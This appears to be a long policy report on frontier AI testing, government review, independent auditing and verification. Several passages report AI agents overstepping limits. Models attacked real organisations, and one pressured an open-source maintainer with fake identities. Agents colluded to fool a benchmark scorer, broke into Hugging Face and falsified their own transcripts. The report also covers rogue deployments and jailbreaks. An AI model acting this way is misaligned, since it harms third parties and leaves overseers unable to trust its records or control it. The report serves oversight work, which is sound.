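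Both results can be right. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI chose a situation in which attacking might help. AISI's headline figure also counts only completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as propensity, and some of the difference between the models may come from Astra being better at completing attacks. AISI considers the main limitation to be that Astra may have noticed the environment was simulated and acted differently as a result. But a reader who had only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model was simply safer than the old one, and AISI's test shows at least one kind of situation where it was not.

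### AISI's own incident

The simulated attacks closely resembled real ones that had happened during AISI's own testing two months earlier. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two attack ranges by running seven models on them, 122 runs in total. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the internet connection open so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would.

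In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, models acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

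Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of its 35, since both of Sol's actions came from the same run. These are poor estimates of how often either model would do it again, because the runs were not independent. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off its staff's access to the most capable models.

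Flaws in the task instructions partly explain what happened. In some runs, a mistake led the model to infer that it could not succeed by permitted means. OpenAI notes that the instructions also named the networks in scope but did not explain how the agents were allowed to use the open internet. Neither flaw fully explains the behavior, since in some runs the model had everything it needed to solve the task as intended and still went outside the task.

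Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and thought this made attacks on real targets entirely predictable. His criticism is largely fair, since AISI accepts that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgment.

AISI promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. It also planned an outside review of the incident by METR. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. AISI ran all of the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. This is much safer, but real attackers have internet access, so the tests may understate what a model can do.

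### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on testing, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified test and a voluntary scheme for sharing models. The full text is in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

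The agencies must develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This phrase could refer to setting the threshold, deciding whether each model meets it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes both.

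Under the voluntary scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that will also get the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. The partners may then have the model for some time before the public does, so the government could see it well over a month before launch, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

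The section ends by ruling out its use to authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limits what officials can do under section 3 but leaves the government's other powers intact. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recounts how an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days in the summer of 2026. A developer that remembers this may feel some pressure to accept an invitation to share its next model.

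### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in August. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor reported that the White House also said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

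The evidence about the framework's contents is much weaker. Unnamed people told Politico that the vetting would apply only to US developers' top-tier products and would exempt cheaper ones. If so, the framework leaves out Chinese open-weight models, although US agencies can download and test those without anyone's cooperation.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department, was the main federal body that tested models before release and published findings. It started under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to the companies' major new models before and after release. In autumn 2026, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,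 after Trump told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

Executive Order 14409 requires the agencies only to consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, and doesn't mention the centre. Within days of the signing, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally. At least one of its findings still became public on 23 July, when AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

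The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April, days after a former Anthropic researcher took charge, the White House asked him to resign. His successor left within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

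The centre still publishes guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent gets around its operator's controls during training or testing. So the centre remains a technical adviser and internal tester, but the order lets the NSA's director decide which models the government treats as dangerous. In June a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If enacted, the bill would make it harder for an administration to sideline the centre.

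### Should the cyber test be secret?

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Mistakes are a real risk, because even a widely used test such as SWE-bench Verified can turn out to be faulty. AISI's Zero Energy range also had a fault, and outsiders know about it only because AISI published it.

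De Mooy's main concern is that developers cannot know which models the government will want to review. She thinks a developer should be able to predict this before a training run ends. Export controls offer a precedent, since for decades the US government published the encryption key lengths that required a licence while keeping its own methods classified. She also wants a time limit on reviews, release by default when it expires, written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal.

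Another weakness of the framework is that its benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help novices make a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking, and a company would not be covered just because it had automated its own research. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join, and that the order relies on existing budgets. It also warns that federal systems could become a target if they hold sensitive details about models.

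Semafor makes a case for keeping government tests secret. On this view, the government has little to hide from the public, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The practical benefit is a head start on new means of attack and defence, which a government would want to keep private anyway. Secret tasks also can't leak into training data, and an adversary who knew what the NSA tests for could learn which attacks the agency does not expect.

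These are good reasons to classify the tasks and the detailed results, but much weaker reasons to hide which kinds of capability trigger a review, how long reviews last or how many models the government has restricted. OpenAI already publishes its cyber thresholds, and an attacker would learn very little from a government threshold that was similarly general.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a partial remedy that keeps the test classified. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres work for the government under long-term agreements, already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and don't depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for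 becoming a trusted partner. De Mooy says about 100 organisations had that status by August, although no criteria had been published.

This would probably catch technical errors, though it would take some extra time and money. It would do less about political pressure, because the Defense Department would choose and fund the assessors, and the NSA is part of that department.

The government's role may change again soon. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced in October, is considering how officials could check companies' safety claims for themselves, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. It is also considering mandatory incident reports and has 120 days to make recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

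### Cooperation between states

The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. If two institutes get similar results with their own tools, those results are less likely to be caused by a fault in one institute's testing software. A wider group of countries ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents in 2025. An international network of institutes, which AISI coordinates, met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods.

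Joint testing lets one state check another's methods and its findings about a particular model. It works only for models that a developer agrees to share, and the developer's government may object, as the reported White House request showed. A British tester who took part in a joint evaluation would still not know which models American companies were using internally or what the NSA had found in its classified tests.

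Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's permission. AISI and the US centre found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability, which gives both governments some idea of how far Chinese developers have got. But a developer may keep a stronger model private, so testing a published model gives only a lower bound on the developer's capabilities.

The United States and China have no comparable arrangement for testing each other's models. After Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel lets one government warn the other about an accident, or ask whether an attack was deliberate. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into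 a government health statistics website. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese ministry's website, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government.

The channel depends on each side reporting honestly. A government that receives a message has no right to inspect the model or the records behind it, and it may hear nothing about a dangerous model that hasn't yet caused an incident. Neither country can use the channel to find out what the other's developers are training, or whether they have paused when they say they have.

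## Independent assessors and what they can verify

The public can't check a developer's claims about its models any more easily than the United States and China can check each other's. Independent assessors can check some of the developer's claims, but how much they can confirm depends on whether they test the model themselves, review the developer's evidence or audit the whole organisation.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

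METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks of METR's own before OpenAI released the model. To test a model this way, an assessor needs to run it many times, preferably with the filters off, and read its reasoning. The assessor doesn't have to trust the developer's scores, but the results apply only to the version it was given.

To review a developer's evidence, assessors need access to documents and staff more than access to the model. When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, the company shared internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. Reviewers can find serious weaknesses this way. METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had problems with its sample size and questions. But reviewers see only the records the company kept and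 handed over.

An audit covers the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains why a sound test of one model can still give a misleading picture. A company might protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, so that a thief could use the model without the safeguards the assessor tested. It might also use a more dangerous model internally. Auditors therefore need access to unreleased models and to records of the company's decisions and its use of computing power. They also need to interview staff to find out whether people follow the written procedures.

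OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence for, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. A company could allow these assessments without letting anyone examine how it decides to release a model.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a reader can rely on an audit. The cost estimates are rough, and the two highest levels share a single estimate.

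| Level | Time and cost | What assessors examine | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, in several versions, with its filters on and off; its reasoning; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them, including how it trained the model |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | One or more systems and wider company practice; samples of training and test logs; safety cases, decision records and interviews | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them |
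| AAL-3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, including its weights; major decisions as the company makes them; detailed accounts of computing power | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this and the hardware, with several separate teams and short-notice inspections | That nobody has a completely new method of evasion or can break well-studied cryptography |

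AAL-1 was the best practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and expected it to become possible by mid-2026.

They consider the two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, out of reach for now, for both technical and organisational reasons. An AAL-3 auditor must be able to detect a major training run that the company didn't mention, which requires reliable records of what all its chips were doing. Nobody has an easy way to produce those records. AAL-4 also requires hardware that can prove what it ran, and inspectors who can tell whether someone has tampered with it.

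AAL-3's organisational requirements are several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, and payment from someone other than the company. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments begin soon, but call both dates uncertain. Some of them work for assessors that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as experience of the work.

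### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer says that its new model is below the threshold for cyberattacks because it can't take over a defended corporate network.

At AAL-1, an assessor might test the model on the assessor's own attack range for three weeks and find that it fails. The assessor could then report finding no evidence of the capability within that time and with that access. This test would reveal an obvious capability, but it could easily miss one that appears only with a better harness or further training. The assessor would also have to trust that the company had supplied the strongest version of its model.

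At AAL-2, the assessor could repeat a sample of the developer's tests and read the records of attempts that the system card left out. It could also examine the model's internals for signs of deliberate underperformance and ask engineers whether they had a better harness. These checks would be enough to expose a company that published only its most reassuring results, but they would probably not reveal an undisclosed second model that was more capable.

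An AAL-3 auditor could make the broader claim that no model in the company is above the threshold. Anthropic did not reveal in its report on Mythos 5.2 that it was about to declare its AI research threshold met, but an auditor who followed major decisions as they happened would probably have known.

AAL-4 is meant to support the claim even if the company is determined to cheat. The higher levels mainly increase confidence that the company reported its tests truthfully and left nothing out. No assurance level can fix a vague threshold or a weak test. If the attack range is much easier to defend than a real network, or the testers never find the right harness, an honest company and a fully informed auditor can both be wrong.

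The opposite claim, that a model is above the threshold, needs much less assurance, because an assessor that has watched the model take over a suitably defended network can confirm it without the company's decision records.

An audit's conclusion can go out of date within days, whatever the level. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each audit list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and that the assurance lapse when any of them changes materially.

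### Is the tested model the one in use?

An assessor can test one version of a model while customers use another. In six hours of expert work, AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method for getting around its safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not run the tests it needed to verify the final version.

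A developer can connect a test to a model by computing a cryptographic hash of the weights and giving it to the assessor before testing begins. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. If the weights on the developer's servers later give the same hash, they are the same weights.

The second calculation is the weak point because a developer that does it alone can copy out the old hash. An outsider or tamper-resistant hardware therefore has to compute the new hash from the weights being used to serve customers. A matching hash also doesn't cover the filters, instructions and tools around the model. If OpenAI fixed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak by changing only its filters, the hash of the weights would have been the same before and after.

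An assessor without access to the weights can send the same prompts to the tested model and the public one and compare the patterns in their answers. Brundage and colleagues list this among the methods for AAL-2. It can reveal that a company has swapped in a different model, but it could miss a small change that affects only rare, dangerous requests.

To check test results, an assessor can choose some recorded attempts at random and rerun them on hardware it controls. If 5% of the records are false, checking 59 of them gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 1% are false, the assessor must check about 300 for the same chance.

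Random checks are much less useful when a single result matters. If a developer recorded 1,000 attack attempts as failures but one had succeeded, an assessor would have to re-run 950 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. Re-running recorded attempts would not reveal one that the developer left out of the records. It also works only if the same inputs reliably produce the same outputs, and small differences between chips can prevent this.

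Developers will be reluctant to copy their weights onto someone else's hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using a data centre that all parties trust not to leak the weights. Another option is a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that runs only code both sides have approved. It hides the assessor's questions from the developer and the weights from the assessor. If the developer also serves customers from such enclaves, the hardware can confirm that the assessed model and the one customers use run the same weights and code.

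This assumes the chip's protection holds. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. The method is also at an early stage. Anthropic and AISI have tried it with software from OpenMined on Nvidia's H100 chips but, according to Brundage and colleagues, only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

None of these methods reveals a model that the developer never declared. To detect one, an assessor needs compute accounting, which means comparing what the developer's chips could have done with what the developer says they did.

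For example, a company with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip-hour provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. If an assessor can confirm 95% of the declared work, 10.8 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The assessor could then rule out a hidden training run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but not one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. To rule out the smaller run, the assessor would have to confirm about 97% of the work. This calculation holds only if the company has declared all its chips.

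### Checking a rival state

Scher and Thiergart ask how two governments, such as those of the United States and China, could verify an agreement on AI when either might use its full resources to cheat. They suggest starting with the chips, because only a few companies make them and a secret data centre may be hard to find. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. New chips could instead report their own location, which servers around the world would check by timing the chips' responses. Inspectors would miss smuggled chips that a country never declared, and someone could defeat remote reporting by extracting the secret key that identifies a chip.

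Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing what they are used for. If the agreement banned large training runs, a country could spread one over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors would have to watch fairly small data centres too. One of the more promising ideas is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. The outside link would be fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for joining a large training run. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code.

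Most of these methods were years from being ready when Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024. The two were still hopeful, because physical inspections can often replace missing technology, and interviews and whistleblower programmes can check many kinds of claims. But their proposals assume strong political support for an agreement, and inspectors can't enter a data centre without the host country's consent.

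Two rivals could verify a limit on training compute more easily than a promise to keep their models below a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Enclaves might eventually let two governments test each other's models without exposing the weights. But Scher and Thiergart warn that many important properties could remain impossible to verify even then, because the science of evaluation is at an early stage.

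### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine how they used AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with non-public information about what the models could do and how the company monitored them.

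METR considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start rogue deployments. It concluded that they could plausibly have started small ones, but lacked the means to make them very hard to stop. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR examined companies over a period rather than a single model at launch, so the report covers internal use that pre-release tests can miss. The companies had no right to approve the report itself, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

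The companies still had other means of control. Until it approved the release of its non-public information, any company could withdraw without the public finding out. If a company with alarming results had withdrawn, the report would have looked more reassuring. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

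METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. A reader commented below the report that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The report has the broad scope of an AAL-2 audit, but it relies heavily on what the companies chose to provide, which is closer to AAL-1.

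### The Hugging Face investigation

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started a large set of runs on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to exploit known software flaws. Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages.

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next few days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to generate correct answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far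 as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI set the period they could investigate. Its own investigation, its planned fixes and earlier incidents during training were out of scope. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators could say whether the redactions mattered, and wrote that none did apart from those they noted.

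Outside scrutiny improved the evidence in this case. OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit. After the investigators raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them a more complete set of records. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and reasoning.

This was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The magazine is critical of OpenAI, which its parent company is suing.

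The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases they saw were small, but they mean that an honest company can give an assessor false records because its model has altered them. In October, METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. Brundage and colleagues include logs that are hard to falsify only in their two highest assurance levels, and the incident is a good reason to introduce them much sooner.

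According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigator needs complete transcripts, interviews with staff, a way to search the training data for similar incidents, and the ability to run every model involved. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes. The reader argued that lawmakers should consider requiring this after serious incidents if companies don't offer it voluntarily.

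The investigation's narrow scope matters because the break-in may not have been an isolated case. In a November lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleged that it was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The investigators had no mandate to look for a wider pattern.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

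On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman then promised the same for OpenAI. These "embedded evaluators" would be able to watch models in training, talk to staff and check whether each company was keeping its safety commitments.

Six days later, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the work, which includes testing models, their alignment and their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

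Accenture's appointment raised an obvious conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025. On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture doesn't appear to meet that condition. It has experience of how businesses use AI, and a company of its size would lose little if a report damaged its relationship with Anthropic, but the joint business still gives it a reason to avoid that.

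In October Anthropic gave METR stronger access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

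Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in this tier with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The outside specialists whose expertise is most relevant to the weapons thresholds therefore have some of the weakest publication rights. Anthropic said it would consider expanding those rights after the review.

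### The dismissals and contracts at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, while it was still negotiating with its assessors. It said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni also said former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties. OpenAI disputed this and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors.

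Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an evaluator. Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide between them. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor, which makes interviews less useful.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

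| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves the staff it can talk to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
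| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Only approved models, documents and researchers; no publication of results on models that are only in internal use |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These arrangements let assessors see much less than an employee can. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI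 replied that standards for this work don't exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Assessors also have difficulty publishing what employees tell them. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, so readers at least know that something is missing. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it cannot request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

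thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For monitoring dangerous capabilities there is a further gap. The four assessments deal with alignment and safeguards, so nobody in this first phase will verify a determination that a model is below a capability threshold.

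Companies have good reasons to restrict access. An assessor that works with several developers could leak one company's methods to another, and its systems may be easier to attack than theirs. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But these risks are a better reason to require assessors to use company laptops and work on site than to let the company choose which employees they may interview.

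### Who pays, who publishes and who accredits

AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free use of AI companies' models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Some critics, among them the former White House adviser David Sacks, doubt that METR is independent, since it has links to people who work for Anthropic or invest in it. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives give it money.

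Publication rights vary by contract. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of METR's unpaid September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text. METR's October agreement with Anthropic gives METR much more freedom. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that anyone could copy, but much less sense for a finding that the company skipped a test.

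No official body decides who is qualified to do this work. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies.

Two California bills addressed the same question in 2025. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. SB 813, as first proposed, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. This defence would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

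The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary accord that company heads signed in September, encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of meeting that commitment. But the company still chooses the auditor and negotiates what the auditor can see. SB 53 doesn't require an outside assessment either, only that a company describe how it uses one.

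The oldest objection to this kind of arrangement is that auditors go soft on the companies that pay them. An auditor that wants another contract has a reason to accept a weak explanation, and a company can replace one that doesn't. Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Auditors disclose their financial relationships with the companies they examine.
- Standard terms make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor.
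- People who move between a company and an auditor observe a waiting period.
- Auditors draw their income from many sources and, at the two highest levels, take no money from the company they audit.

These measures would help, but an unpaid assessor can also have reasons to hold back. METR took no money for the Frontier Risk Report and still left out some unflattering claims, because it depends on the companies for access. Pooled funding would not remove that dependence as long as each company can decide whether to invite the assessor back.

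Brundage and colleagues also recommend that when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should report an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would give companies a reason to grant access even under a voluntary arrangement, provided the auditor can publish its conclusion. A legal right of access would go further, because the auditor could publish a damaging report without losing future access.

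## Whether a warning leads to action

An assessor with full access and freedom to publish still can't make a company change anything. Transformer argues that testing of models such as GPT-5.5 by outsiders achieves little if the developer has no obligation to listen to them.

Companies sometimes act on warnings from their own tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its early-warning level for cyberattacks. It thought a later revision might reach the threshold itself within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) welcomed Google's disclosure but objected that Google alone had decided how to set the threshold, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. A warning from outside is a harder test of whether a company will act, because the company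 has less control over what the testers look for.

### The Belfer Center study

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, examines what outside warnings led to. For the paper, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler gathered 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports date from March 2023 to August 2026 and contain 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

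Most of those findings called for no response, so the researchers kept only adverse findings that were based on evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that could be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of the 211 that remained, 179 also met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk. Using the developers' frameworks was a good choice because a company can't easily dismiss a danger that its own industry has promised to manage.

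The researchers then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each of the 179 findings. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the outside finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the findings (86.0%).

Governments did little more with the findings. Forty of the 211 adverse findings had some documented use in policy, but only one case involved binding action.

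### What the missing responses show

The 86% figure (154 of 179 findings) reflects only what companies made public, so the other 14% (25 findings) is a minimum for how often they acted. If companies had privately acted on half of the 154, the true share would be 57% (102 of 179).

Companies probably acted more often than they said. The AI Security Institute gives its results to developers privately, and a developer that fixes a problem before launch may never mention who found it. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards vary a lot in how they describe outside involvement and often omit details of the methods. A company may also replace a model every few months, and the new version may no longer have the problem. For the latest findings, companies had at most a few months to respond before the study came out.

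*Unmitigated?* (2026) reports that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies did not publicly acknowledge any AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. So when a company says nothing about a particular finding, this may be partly because it says little about AI risks in general.

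The definition can also make companies look better than they are, because a documented fix counts as a response even if it doesn't work. For example, OpenAI's statement that it had fixed the GPT-5.5 jailbreak could count, even though the AI Security Institute couldn't verify the fix.

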